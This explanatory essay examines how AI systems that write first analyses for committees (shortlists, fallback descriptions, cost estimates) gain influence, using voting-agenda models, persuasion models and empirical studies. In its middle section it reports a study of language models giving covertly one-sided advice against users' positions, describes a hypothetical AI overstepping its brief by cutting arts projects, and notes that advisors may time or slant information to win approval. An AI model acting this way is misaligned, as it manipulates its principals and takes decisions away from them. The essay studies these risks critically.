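# How AI advisors gain influence by framing options before humans deliberate

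## What a first analysis does and how its influence can be measured

Committees that award grants or pass budgets usually start from a first analysis, a document that lists, describes or rates the options before the people who decide begin to discuss them. Clerks, consultants and budget offices have long written these analyses. AI systems now write some of them, mostly large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language. These systems can change the outcome even though they have no vote, and political scientists, economists and psychologists have each studied part of how that happens.

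Suppose a city committee has forty funding proposals and money for only a few. Before the members meet, an AI system reads all forty, shortlists ten, estimates what each proposal would cost and writes a two-page summary. The members read the summary, but most never open the proposals themselves.

### Five routes to the outcome

The shortlist fixes the option set, the alternatives that members treat as available. A member who would have fought for one of the thirty excluded proposals may never learn that it existed. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026), a study of 959 proposals to an Indian national program, treats the loss of good proposals before any expert sees them as a central risk of early screening. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, similarly attributes the power of AI assistants to their control over which options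 appear and in what order, though the user still makes the choice.

The summary may also specify the fallback outcome, which is what happens if the committee rejects a proposal. A committee told that "without this grant the youth centre closes" may vote very differently from one told that "without this grant the youth centre keeps last year's funding".

A first analysis also estimates costs and benefits. A projected cost of $90,000 instead of $60,000 can lead people to reject a project, even if the analysis contains no negative language. Official budget estimates have this kind of effect on bills in the US Congress.

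The wording and order of the analysis also matter. Framing means presenting something so that some considerations stand out more than others. For example, the analysis could say that the youth centre "gives 200 teenagers somewhere to go" or that it "serves three evenings a week at public expense", and both may be true. Finally, the analysis supplies the first number. Anchoring occurs when a number people see early pulls their later judgments toward it. It differs from ordinary persuasion because a member may distrust the estimate and still move toward it.

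Human staff also have these five powers, but they are usually divided among several people. A clerk removes incomplete applications, orders the agenda and writes the covering note, and so controls selection, wording and often the description of the fallback. A budget office estimates costs, supplies the first number and defines what "no change" means. The AI system in the example does all of this overnight in one document.

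### Why the voting rule matters

Suppose five members want to spend 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 thousand dollars on the youth centre, and each prefers sums closer to their own figure. The member at 40 is the median voter, because two members want to spend less and two want to spend more. Under an open rule, which lets members amend a proposal, they can keep amending until they reach 40, because 40 beats any other sum in a head-to-head majority vote.

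Under a closed rule, members can only accept or reject a proposal. If the proposal is 70 and the fallback is zero, the median voter, whose ideal is 40, dislikes 70 but prefers it to zero. The median voter therefore joins the two members who want to spend more, and 70 passes by three votes to two. If the fallback is instead last year's grant of 30, the median voter prefers the fallback and the proposal fails. The setter model, a formal account of the power to propose, covers the general case.

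Whoever describes the fallback can therefore matter about as much as the agenda setter, who decides which proposal goes to a vote, at least when members trust the description. An open rule, which lets members offer amendments, protects them against an extreme proposal but does little about projects left off the shortlist, since members won't move to restore a project they haven't heard of.

### Influence is a comparison

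The influence of a first analysis is the difference between the decision the committee reaches with it and the one it would have reached without it, or with another competent analysis in its place. This is close to the usual definition in political science. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, adopts an older definition of influence as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. The difference is hard to measure because the committee meets only once, so no one can observe the decision it would otherwise have reached.

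The measured influence of a first analysis depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with no analysis measures the influence anyone would have by writing first, while comparing it with another competent analysis measures what this particular author adds. The second comparison is the useful one for a committee choosing between an AI system and a clerk, because with forty files to review, someone will write a first analysis either way.

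That figure may be smaller than people expect, since competent humans disagree so much. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The scores of two expert reviewers had an average rank correlation of only 0.24, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so swapping one reviewer for another would already change the ranking a good deal. The best of six fairly small language models had a correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, after reading only two sections of each application.

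Members of the funding panels agreed with one another more, with a correlation of 0.38. They had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panelists use the scale more consistently. That may well be right, but a shared first analysis would also bring their scores closer together, and the correlations cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

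Agreement with an AI system is a poor sign of influence because people would often have made the same decision without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or may leave on a signature. A risk-scoring formula, much simpler than a language model, produced a recommendation in every case, and chance determined whether the judge saw it. The decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9 percent when the judge did not, so seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. If seeing the recommendation also led the judge to decide against it in some cases, it changed more decisions than this net figure shows. The judge's error rate did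 not improve.

Agreement among the members is not a reliable guide either. Several of them may have asked similar chatbots similar questions before the meeting, and AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* warns that this kind of convergence can be mistaken for consensus.

Disagreement does not rule out influence either. If members would have spent 40 on their own, the analyst recommended 80 and they settled on 60, the analyst still raised spending by 20. Dür points out that a lobby which fails to get its way may have prevented something worse. He also notes that a researcher who watches only the final stage of a law may see hardly any lobbying and conclude that lobbyists were powerless, when they had already shaped the draft. Someone studying shortlists could make the same mistake by looking only at the final choice.

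An analysis is useful only if it can change something, so influence is not bad in itself. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, a February 2026 account of its own grantmaking, describes how the funder ran its usual selection and then showed AI reports to the decision-makers before they closed the shortlist. The reports raised points that human reviewers had missed about marginal proposals. On more than 200 past applications, the AI rankings also did as well as the reviewers at identifying projects that the funder went on to support. This measure is limited because it rewards resemblance to earlier choices, but the funder had no better one.

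The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, was able to partly compare selection with and without an AI filter. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the foundation ran the filter in secret alongside its normal selection process. Three text classifiers, trained on earlier proposals and their scores, unanimously flagged 116 of 546 proposals for removal. Human checkers overruled the classifiers on 30 of these, so the filter would have removed 86. The normal process funded one of the 86.

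The measured influence on who gets money is therefore at least one project. Losing it would have been a mistake only if the panel was right to fund it, and the outside reviewers had been divided. Two human checkers had agreed to drop it, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suspect that knowing the algorithm's verdict swayed them. It may have, but the checkers also rejected another project that the foundation funded, and no classifier had flagged that one.

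### The weight of advice

For numerical judgments psychologists have a handy measure, the weight of advice. It gives the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A committee member who first says 40, is advised 80 and ends at 60 has given the advice a weight of (60 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the member ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully.

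*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) used the measure in a game that resembles the committee's work. Sixty-nine people on a university course played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a municipal grant program. They made a first forecast, saw a recommendation and then made a final forecast. The average weight was 0.38 for advice labeled as coming from the city's own AI system, 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance, so no live AI system or expert was involved.

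The human expert seems to have had slightly more influence than the other sources. But when Liu and Sinchaisri fitted a single weight to all the rounds for each source, a method that gives more weight to rounds with a wide gap between forecast and advice, the city's AI system ranked first at 0.65, and each of the others got 0.55. Players also met the sources in a fixed sequence and on different tasks, so neither ranking is very reliable. The evidence does show that players moved a substantial part of the way toward the advice, and their average error in these rounds fell from 69.4 to 45.6. Some of that gain might have come from thinking again, since no group reconsidered its forecasts without advice.

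The formula can give meaningless scores when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, a member who starts at 79, hears 80 and ends at 82 scores 3. Liu and Sinchaisri therefore left out cases where the advice and the first estimate differed by less than five units, and limited the remaining scores to between 0 and 1.

A more basic limit is that the weight of advice formula needs a first estimate. It therefore suits a human-first workflow, in which people record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. The city committee works AI-first, so its members have no earlier estimate to compare with their final one. The only way to measure the analysis's effect is to compare the members with other people who saw a different analysis or none. The formula also doesn't account for the thirty proposals that never reached the meeting.

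### Influence, manipulation and overreach

Suppose the AI system ranks the youth centre last. If the summary gives the expensive lease as the reason and members can check the lease, this is ordinary influence. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, often because it is hidden. A summary that lists the youth centre's drawbacks but leaves out the same drawbacks in rival projects could reasonably count as manipulation, since members would think they were weighing the evidence without knowing that its selection favoured the rival projects.

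Something similar happens when language models give advice. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six models pick a side on 220 contested questions. In fresh conversations, they then posed each question as a user who leaned one way and wanted help thinking it through. When the user leaned against the model's chosen side, 46 percent of replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16 percent when the two matched. Of the critical replies, 85 percent did not state any view as the model's own. The gap between 46 and 16 percent would remain even if a model's answer to a forced question did not reflect a view it held. The experiment had no human readers, so it shows a hidden tilt in the text but not whether that tilt would influence anyone.

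Advisory overreach is a different fault. An advisor overreaches when it settles matters, such as goals or trade-offs, that it was asked only to inform, even if it does so openly. If the committee wanted cost estimates and the system removed every arts project on the grounds that jobs matter more than culture, that would be overreach even if the system stated this reason at the top of the first page.

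Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative note from a research group, gives a good example of an advisor respecting the goals of the person it advises. A legislative aide asks which two or three of a dozen health bills a senator should push. The senator wants bills that can pass and that will be popular with constituents. In the recommended answer, the advisor picks bills by those two tests, then separately and openly mentions that a pandemic preparedness bill fails both but could matter enormously. Putting that bill in the top three without saying so would have replaced the senator's goals with the advisor's.

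The line is harder to find when the people in charge have not said what they want. If a committee asks an AI advisor for the ten best proposals out of forty without saying what "best" means, it leaves the advisor to decide how to trade one merit against another.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Formal models, such as the very simple one of the five-member vote, show what follows from stated assumptions about preferences and rules, but not whether real members reason that way. The record of official budget estimates covers decisions with real money at stake, but when a bill changes after an estimate, something else may have caused the change. Randomized experiments isolate a cause, but many of them, like the city manager game, test people who have little to lose and who decide alone, while committee members argue with each other.

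In real committees, researchers often have to rely on documents, interviews and a comparison of what people wanted with what they got. Dür thinks tracing a decision step by step tends to understate influence, because a gap in the record looks like an absence of influence. Comparing wishes with outcomes tends to overstate it, because other factors may have contributed to the outcome. Asking participants who was influential measures reputation. He recommends combining methods, but admits it is unclear what researchers should do when the methods give different results.

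## Formal models of the power to propose

The five-member vote on the youth centre is a small example of the setter model, which Romer and Rosenthal (1978) developed for public budgets in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. Economists had mostly assumed that majority voting delivers whatever the median voter wants, but that result depends on competition. Two candidates who both want a majority will move toward the median voter's position, whereas a school board that puts a single budget on the ballot has no rival and no reason to stop at the median.

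### One proposal and one vote

As in the youth centre vote, each voter likes a budget less the further it lies from their ideal, in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The setter wants the largest budget that can pass. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe the town needs more schooling, so the model doesn't depend on greed. The setter knows what the voters want and offers them one figure under a closed rule. The law fixes the fallback outcome, so the setter cannot change it.

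Suppose that losses are symmetric, so that a voter minds a budget 10 too high exactly as much as one 10 too low. The median voter's ideal is 50 and the fallback is 20. A "no" leaves the median voter 30 short. A budget of 80 leaves the same voter 30 over, which is just as bad, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. Everyone with an ideal above 50 strictly prefers 80 to 20, so 80 passes. At 81 the median voter switches to "no", along with everyone who wants less, and the proposal fails. For any fallback below the median, then:

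largest budget that passes = 2 × median ideal − fallback

| Fallback | Result with the median at 50 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 |

Once the fallback reaches 50, the setter cannot win approval for more spending, because any increase would move spending further from the ideals of the median voter and everyone who wants less. In the last row, spending is still 20 above the median voter's ideal, but only because the law sets the fallback at that level and the setter does not want to propose a cut.

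A worse fallback helps the setter because voters can choose only between the proposal and the fallback. "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat," as Romer and Rosenthal put it. In the youth centre example, where the median voter wants 40, the setter can get 80 if the fallback is zero, but only 50 if it is last year's 30. The median voter who accepts 80 would have preferred 50, or even 75, but neither is on the ballot.

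Their example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. In the model, the worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters approve, and if it is bad enough, they approve a bridge so expensive that every one of them would have preferred a cheaper one. On ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, by contrast, if a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size doesn't depend on the old bridge's condition. The example also drops the assumption of symmetric losses, so the deciding voter is not always the median voter and changes several times as the old bridge improves. The formula above therefore holds only when losses are symmetric, but approved spending on the new bridge still falls as the old one gets better.

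Romer and Rosenthal therefore warned about zero-base budgeting, which Congress was considering at the time. It was meant to cut waste by requiring agencies to justify each program from scratch every few years. But if an agency controls the proposal and most members would never let the program die, a fallback of zero helps the agency win a larger budget. By the same logic, a large majority of voters may be better off if the setter can raise some tax without their approval, since this lifts the fallback above zero.

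They also saw an advantage in controlled agendas. When there is a fallback option, open competition between proposals can cycle from one to another without settling anything, whereas a single vote on a single proposal always produces a decision, and with little effort.

### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal suggested Oregon as a test of the setter model. A school district there could raise a certain amount of tax without a vote, but needed a referendum to raise more. This fallback amount was based on what the district had spent in 1916, increased by 6 percent a year. It varied widely between districts and was often zero. Superintendents had no say in it, which made Oregon a very good natural experiment. If the median voter always got their way, the fallback should not affect spending, whereas under the setter model, districts with a low fallback should spend more.

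Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, examined 111 Oregon districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. The first proposal averaged $957 per student. After allowing for family income, tax costs and the number of students per family, they estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Proposals were about 14.3 percent higher where voters perceived the fallback budget to be just below this threshold than where they perceived it to be just above. The threat of closure was real, because failed votes had closed schools in some districts for months.

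The simple model does less well away from the threshold. Above $211, a 10 percent higher fallback was associated with proposals about 1.8 percent *higher*, whereas the formula implies that they should fall. This does not quite refute the model, because *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) had extended it to a setter who is unsure who will vote, and in that version a better fallback can either raise or lower the proposal. Still, the Oregon figures are better evidence that voters pay to avoid a disaster than that they trade off each dollar of fallback as the formula suggests.

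The finding most relevant to first analyses is Ladha and colleagues' estimate that voters overlooked 97 percent of the state aid their school districts received. This aid averaged about $229 per student, and districts would keep it if the referendum failed. Had voters counted it, nearly all the districts would have been above the threshold. By this estimate, the overlooked aid raised proposed spending by roughly 30 percent directly, and in many districts by another 14.3 percent because the fallback looked worse than it was. The estimate comes from spending patterns rather than from asking voters what they believed. But if it is even roughly right, people's beliefs about the fallback matter more than the actual fallback, even when the law has fixed it.

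Superintendents could try again after a defeat. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. In theory, a setter with several chances should propose a large budget first and then reduce it, but most superintendents whose first proposal failed cut it only slightly or not at all. Of the 42 defeated first proposals, 16 went back to the voters unchanged, three went back slightly larger and 23 were cut, only ten of them by more than 2 percent. Ladha and colleagues suspect that unchanged budgets could pass because the prospect of closed schools brings out parents who had stayed at home.

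All this evidence compares districts that differ in many ways. In May 1987 Oregon voters changed the fallback itself by creating a "safety net" that let a district go on levying the last amount its voters had approved. The measure passed by 223,417 votes to 178,839, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, used the change to test the model again. Before 1987 the fallback was often zero or very low, and from 1987 through 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. They found that the safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

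Districts used the safety net at once. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* reported that in the first autumn, 37 of the state's 304 districts, with about 65,000 students or 15 percent of enrollment, were running their schools on it after voters had turned down their levies. Two years later, Education Week (1989) reported that about 100 districts still had no permanent tax base and had to ask voters for money every year. A before-and-after comparison can pick up other changes in the state, but this one goes in the direction the model implies, and the reform did alter the fallback.

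The model also shows that such a reform cannot undo a budget won under the old fallback. Suppose a fallback of 20 allowed a superintendent to get 80 last year. The safety net now makes 80 the fallback, well above the median voter's 50, and voters cannot get a cut unless the superintendent offers one. Otherwise, only inflation reduces the budget's real value, because the guarantee was in nominal dollars. A committee that treats last year's budget as the neutral starting point may likewise be preserving a budget won by threatening a worse fallback.

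### Committees in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can fix everyone's preferences and then vary who makes the proposals. An early study, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), found that within a range of circumstances it seemed possible to control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda. The researchers added that nobody yet knew how wide that range was.

Eavey and Miller (1983) tested a stronger claim in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*. The economist William Niskanen, from whom Romer and Rosenthal had borrowed the idea of budget-maximizing bureaus, assumed that a bureau with a monopoly on proposals can impose its favorite among the options that beat the status quo. In the experiments, the monopoly let the setter bargain with the voting body but not dictate the outcome.

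One possible reason is that the median voter in the model is exactly indifferent at 80, so a little resentment at being squeezed is enough to defeat the proposal. If the setter asks for 70 instead, the median voter would lose something by voting "no". The formula would then give an upper limit, and sensible setters would ask for less.

Two other experiments bear more directly on advisors. Altfeld and Miller (1984), in *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence*, separated control of the agenda from expertise, which usually go together in a real bureau, and found that a monopoly on either could let an outsider influence a committee. Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, tested competing proposers, the standard remedy for monopoly, on three-person committees and found that simply duplicating a bureau's functions was not enough. These experiments used small groups and small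 stakes, so the size of the effects may not transfer to a city budget.

### Several proposals in a row

Real committees rarely vote just once. When the only question is how much to spend, further rounds of voting don't change the result in the model. Once the budget is 80, the setter wants more and the median voter wants less, so no other figure would be better for both. But options often differ in several ways at once. Majorities can then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a setter can exploit this cycle.

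*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the agenda setter's power with an example based on rankings of four policies. The setter makes proposals but has no vote.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

Two of the three voters on a committee prefer w to x, two prefer x to y, and two prefer y to z, yet all three prefer z to w. The committee's fallback starts as z, the agenda setter's worst outcome, and the winner of each vote becomes the new fallback.

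Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that if voters treat every vote as the last, the setter can lead them through a series of majority votes to an outcome they all like less than the one they started with. For example, the setter proposes y against z, then x against y, then w against x. Each proposal wins by two votes to one, and the committee ends up with w.

Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast objected in 1984 that experienced legislators look ahead, but they kept the assumption that the setter announces the whole list of proposals in advance. The list y, x, w now produces only y, because voters can see that accepting x would lead to w, and a majority prefers y to w. The setter does better by announcing x and then y. If x fails, y will beat z, so voters are really choosing between x and y, and x wins. But no list announced in advance will produce w, because a majority prefers z to w, and y,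 the only policy that beats z, also beats w. Foresight therefore seems to protect the voters, at least partly.

Ali and colleagues remove the announced list. Their setter can adapt each proposal to the last vote but cannot make binding promises, so the change could help either the setter or the voters. With three or more rounds, the setter gets w again, even though the voters look ahead.

The argument works backward from the last round, in which the setter proposes the policy it likes best among those a majority prefers to the current fallback. That policy is y when the fallback is z, x when it is y, and w when it is x. Each round therefore moves the committee one step along the chain. If y passes the opening vote against z, the two remaining rounds lead to w, but if y fails, they lead only from z to x. The opening vote is thus in effect a choice between w and x, and voters 1 and 3 pass y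 because they prefer w. The same two voters carry the later rounds for the same reason.

Voter 3 votes for a path that ends at w, even though voter 3 prefers z, which is already in place, because z would not last. If voter 3 helps to reject the opening proposal, voters 1 and 2 will pass the next one and the committee will finish at x, the outcome voter 3 likes least. All three voters would do better if they agreed to reject every proposal and keep z, but the agreement would have to be binding, since voters 2 and 3 would both rather replace z with y in the last round. Ali and colleagues leave voting blocs of this kind for later work.

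The result depends on a condition called manipulability. For every policy except the setter's first choice, there must be another policy that both the setter and a majority prefer. If even one policy has no such alternative, the setter may get stuck there. The condition almost always fails when the only question is the size of a budget, because no change satisfies both the setter and a majority once the sum lies between the amount the median voter prefers and the amount the setter prefers. When policies vary along two dimensions, it fails whenever the setter's ideal policy lies outside the area spanned by the voters' ideals. With three or more dimensions, if voters judge policies by their distance from an ideal point, it holds for almost every arrangement of ideals, even when the voters nearly agree with each other and the setter is far away. It also holds whenever the group is dividing money.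 A setter facing a simple question therefore gains by tying it to unrelated matters, including ones that are already settled.

The setter also needs enough rounds. With a finite list of options, one round fewer than the number of options is always sufficient, and three rounds are sufficient when a simple majority decides how to divide money. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an earlier theoretical article, shows that Shepsle and Weingast's limit on the setter's influence applies to one type of agenda. Other types, common in Congress, give the setter more influence, even over voters who look ahead.

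Finally, the setter needs a deadline. Ali and colleagues contrast their result with work by Diermeier and Fong (2011) and by Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in which reconsideration can go on forever. In one version, the process stops only when the setter leaves the current policy alone or loses a vote. Starting from z, the setter gets no further than y. A majority would like to move from y to x, but nothing could stop the setter from going on to w, and a majority prefers y to w, so the policy stays at y. A known last round solves this problem, because voters know that if they accept x in that round, it will be final. Setters do best with several rounds and a fixed end, and endless reconsideration never leaves them better off than a single take-it-or-leave-it vote. A setter with no natural deadline therefore has a reason to invent one, for instance by declaring a crisis.

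The word "dictator", which Ali and colleagues use, may overstate the proposer's power in practice. Their theorems assume that people know each other's preferences exactly and reason backward without error. Oregon's superintendents, who mostly resubmitted rejected budgets with little or no change, hardly fit that description. Ali and colleagues do cite evidence that committee chairs in Congress have outsized influence on policy, which fits their theory but would also fit many others.

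### A draft that nobody has to vote on

An AI system that writes the first analysis lacks most of what makes a setter strong. It can't put its draft to a vote or stop a member from proposing something else, and it doesn't choose the fallback. But it may benefit from what Romer and Rosenthal identified as the basis of the setter's power, "barriers to entry" for rival proposals. A legal monopoly is one such barrier, but they noted that their framework also suits California's popular initiatives, where writing a new alternative is expensive. A committee that receives a finished draft the night before its meeting faces a similar barrier because it has little time to write an alternative.

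A simple bound shows how much this could matter. It is an illustration and not a published result. Go back to a single sum of money with symmetric losses, and let the committee write its own alternative at a cost of *c*. The cost is in the same units as the budget, so *c* = 10 means that the median voter would put up with a budget 10 away from the ideal to avoid the work. Under an open rule the committee's own alternative ends up at the median. The median voter then has three choices:

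- accept the draft, and lose the distance between the draft and the median
- take the fallback, and lose the distance between the fallback and the median
- write an alternative, and lose *c*

The median voter accepts the draft only if its distance from the median is no greater than either of the other two losses. Hence:

largest shift from the median = the smaller of *c* and the fallback's distance from the median

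With the median at 50, the fallback at 20 and the effort of rewriting, *c*, at 10, a draft can move the outcome to at most 60, compared with 80 for the setter. If *c* is 30 or more, the maximum goes back up to 80. If the fallback is 45, it becomes the tighter limit and the maximum is 55. A draft that proposes 50 shifts nothing. The bound is the same whether a shift is deliberate or an honest mistake, and whether the drafter is an AI or a clerk.

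Being able to rewrite the draft also protects members from a misleading account of the fallback. Suppose the fallback is 40 but the summary lists it as 20. In a take-it-or-leave-it vote, this error raises the most a setter can get from 60 to 80. If members can rewrite the draft and *c* is 10, the limit is 60 either way. Oregon's voters, who overlooked the state aid, had no such protection. Rewriting also helps when the fallback is high. If the fallback is 70, the committee is stuck at 70 in the setter model, but with rewriting and the same *c*, members need not accept anything above 60.

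The value of *c* depends on what members would have to redo. Crossing out 80 and writing 50 takes almost no effort, so a draft should have little influence over a single visible figure that members already have views about. Rebuilding a shortlist from forty applications could take someone a weekend. That person does all the work while everyone shares the benefit, so the job may go undone even when it would be worth doing for the committee as a whole. A second AI system might cut the work to a few minutes, though Eavey's experiment is a reason not to assume that a duplicate analyst is enough. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between setters would bring the result all the way back to the median.

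The bound has a serious gap because it needs a median. When forty projects compete for one budget, the problem is how to divide money, and almost any package can lose to some other package. Writing an alternative then leads to no definite outcome, and the member who writes it may become the new setter. The results on repeated proposals don't fully apply either. An AI assistant that revises a package overnight at the members' request produces a series of proposals with a deadline, but it has no monopoly, because members decide what to ask for and can put forward packages of their own. It would come much closer to having one if the chair accepted only motions from the assistant's list.

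The bound also assumes that the median voter's ideal is fixed. If the analysis leads members to believe that the youth centre does more good than they had thought, the median ideal might rise from 50 to 65. With *c* still at 10, a draft of 75 could then pass. An advisor can cause such a shift by supplying information, without proposing anything.

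## Formal models of an advisor who can only inform

For more than forty years, economists have studied advisors who can supply information but not make proposals. Their models show how information alone can determine a decision, even when everyone involved reasons well.

### Real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a principal, such as a board or a committee, can carry out one project or none. The projects look identical until someone investigates, and at least one is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The principal and the advisor each learn either the value of every project or nothing. The principal learns the values with probability E, and the advisor with probability e.

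An informed principal picks their own favorite and has no need of the advisor. If only the advisor is informed, the advisor recommends the project it likes best and the principal accepts, because that project is still worth something to them. Hence:

advisor's real authority = (1 − E) × e

If members of the city committee read one file in five, E is roughly 0.2. An AI system that reads everything might have an e of 0.95, which gives it a real authority of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. This figure rises as the members read less, although their formal authority does not change.

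| Chance that members know the best option (E) | Advisor's real authority when e = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 |

The principal also chooses how much to read, and reads less when the advisor is better informed or more trusted. Suppose the advisor's favorite is worth on average 80 percent as much to the committee as the committee's own favorite, and the burden of reading rises with the square of E. With suitable units, the committee's best choice is E = 1 − 0.8e. If the advisor is a clerk with an e of 0.5, the committee sets E at 0.6 and the clerk's real authority is 0.2. If an AI system with an e of 0.95 replaces the clerk, the committee cuts E to 0.24 and the advisor's real authority rises to 0.72. If the committee had kept E at 0.6, the advisor's real authority would have risen only to 0.38.

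The committee is still better off, because it now gets about 82 percent of the best possible value, up from 76 percent, and spends less time reading. Real authority measures control rather than harm, which comes from misplaced trust. If the system's favorites are worth only 30 percent as much to the committee, but members still believe the figure is 80 percent, the committee gets only 46 percent of the best possible value.

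Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency also raise an advisor's real authority. They point out that outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished thesis usually have to accept it for lack of time. An advisor with a self-serving proposal may therefore want to deliver it late, though lateness can arouse suspicion. Sharing the job of reviewing the advisor's work among several principals often raises the advisor's authority too, because each principal gets only part of the benefit of careful reading. But if reading quickly becomes much harder the more one person does, several part-time readers watch the advisor better than one diligent reader could.

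Members who haven't read the files can still use some of their formal authority by refusing to approve anything until the advisor shows that its recommendation isn't one of the harmful projects. This only works if they can check the evidence.

### Vague advice

An advisor who is asked how much to spend can overstate or understate the amount. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an advisor who knows the relevant number, can say anything without penalty, and wants a somewhat different decision than the person it advises wants. In equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, the advisor in effect reports only a range that contains the number. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

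Suppose the right grant for the youth centre is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The advisor knows the figure and would like the committee to spend 10 more than that. Exact reports can't work, because if the committee believed them, the advisor would add 10 to each one. But two broad answers can be credible. "Low" means below 30, and the committee responds by granting 15, the middle of that range. "High" means above 30, and the committee grants 65. If the right grant is exactly 30, the advisor wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The advisor prefers to say "low" below that point and "high" above it, so it has no reason to lie.

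The table gives the most informative outcome possible for different degrees of bias.

| Extra spending the advisor wants | Ranges it can credibly report | Committee's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 14.5 |
| 25 or more | 1 (no information) | 25 |

The committee still grants 50 on average, which is also the average of the right amounts, so the advisor's bias doesn't raise average spending. The bias only makes the advice less precise, and both the committee and the advisor would be better off if the advisor could commit to telling the truth.

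All this assumes that the committee knows the size and direction of the bias. Members who take a padded figure at face value overspend by 10 every time. This case is more worrying for AI advice, because members can't correct for a bias if they don't know its direction.

### Persuasion by a truthful test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models an advisor who chooses what to investigate but must report the result truthfully. Its example is a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers apply to grant decisions.

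A committee is reviewing 100 projects, 30 of which are good. It can't tell which, and it approves a project only if it is at least 50 percent confident that the project is good. Without a test it approves nothing, and with a perfect test it approves 30. An advisor who wants as many approvals as possible can get more by designing a test that all 30 good projects pass, along with 30 of the 70 bad ones. A lenient criterion, such as whether the application describes a plausible plan, might work this way. A project that passes has a 50 percent chance of being good, so the committee approves all 60, even though it knows that only 30 of the 100 are good.

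When the share of good projects is below the confidence the committee requires, the general rule is:

largest share approved = share of good projects ÷ confidence required

The committee gains nothing from this test. Without it, members reject everything and are right about 70 projects. With it, they are still right about 70, because they correctly approve 30 and correctly reject 40. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that in cases like the example, the advisor's best test always leaves the committee certain that the rejected projects are bad and only just willing to approve the others.

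A more demanding committee is harder to exploit. Robertson extends the example to a judge who is especially averse to convicting an innocent person. If a wrong approval harms the committee twice as much as a right decision benefits it, Robertson's payoffs imply a required confidence of 75 percent. The advisor can then get at most 40 projects approved, 30 of them good. But the advisor has to know how cautious the committee is to design the best test.

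The most important assumption is that the committee knows how the advisor designed the test. Members must also share the advisor's starting estimate that 30 percent of projects are good, and revise it correctly after seeing the result. The ban on hiding results matters less, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcome is the same if the advisor can withhold results, as long as members know which test it ran and can verify whatever it reports.

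They also prove that no other form of communication would get the advisor more than 60 approvals. But this limit holds only if the committee understands the test. If members mistake a lenient test for a strict one, an advisor could pass all 100 projects and have every one approved. The model therefore fits a published scoring rule, applied to every application, much better than it fits a free-form AI summary, where members may not know what instructions the system followed.

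### Persuading a group

A test can't make a single decision-maker who understands it worse off on average, but it can make a group worse off. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example with three voters. Restated for a committee, the example is a project that will benefit one of three neighborhoods, each equally likely, and each member represents a different one. A member gains 1.1 if the project benefits their own neighborhood and loses 1 if it benefits another.

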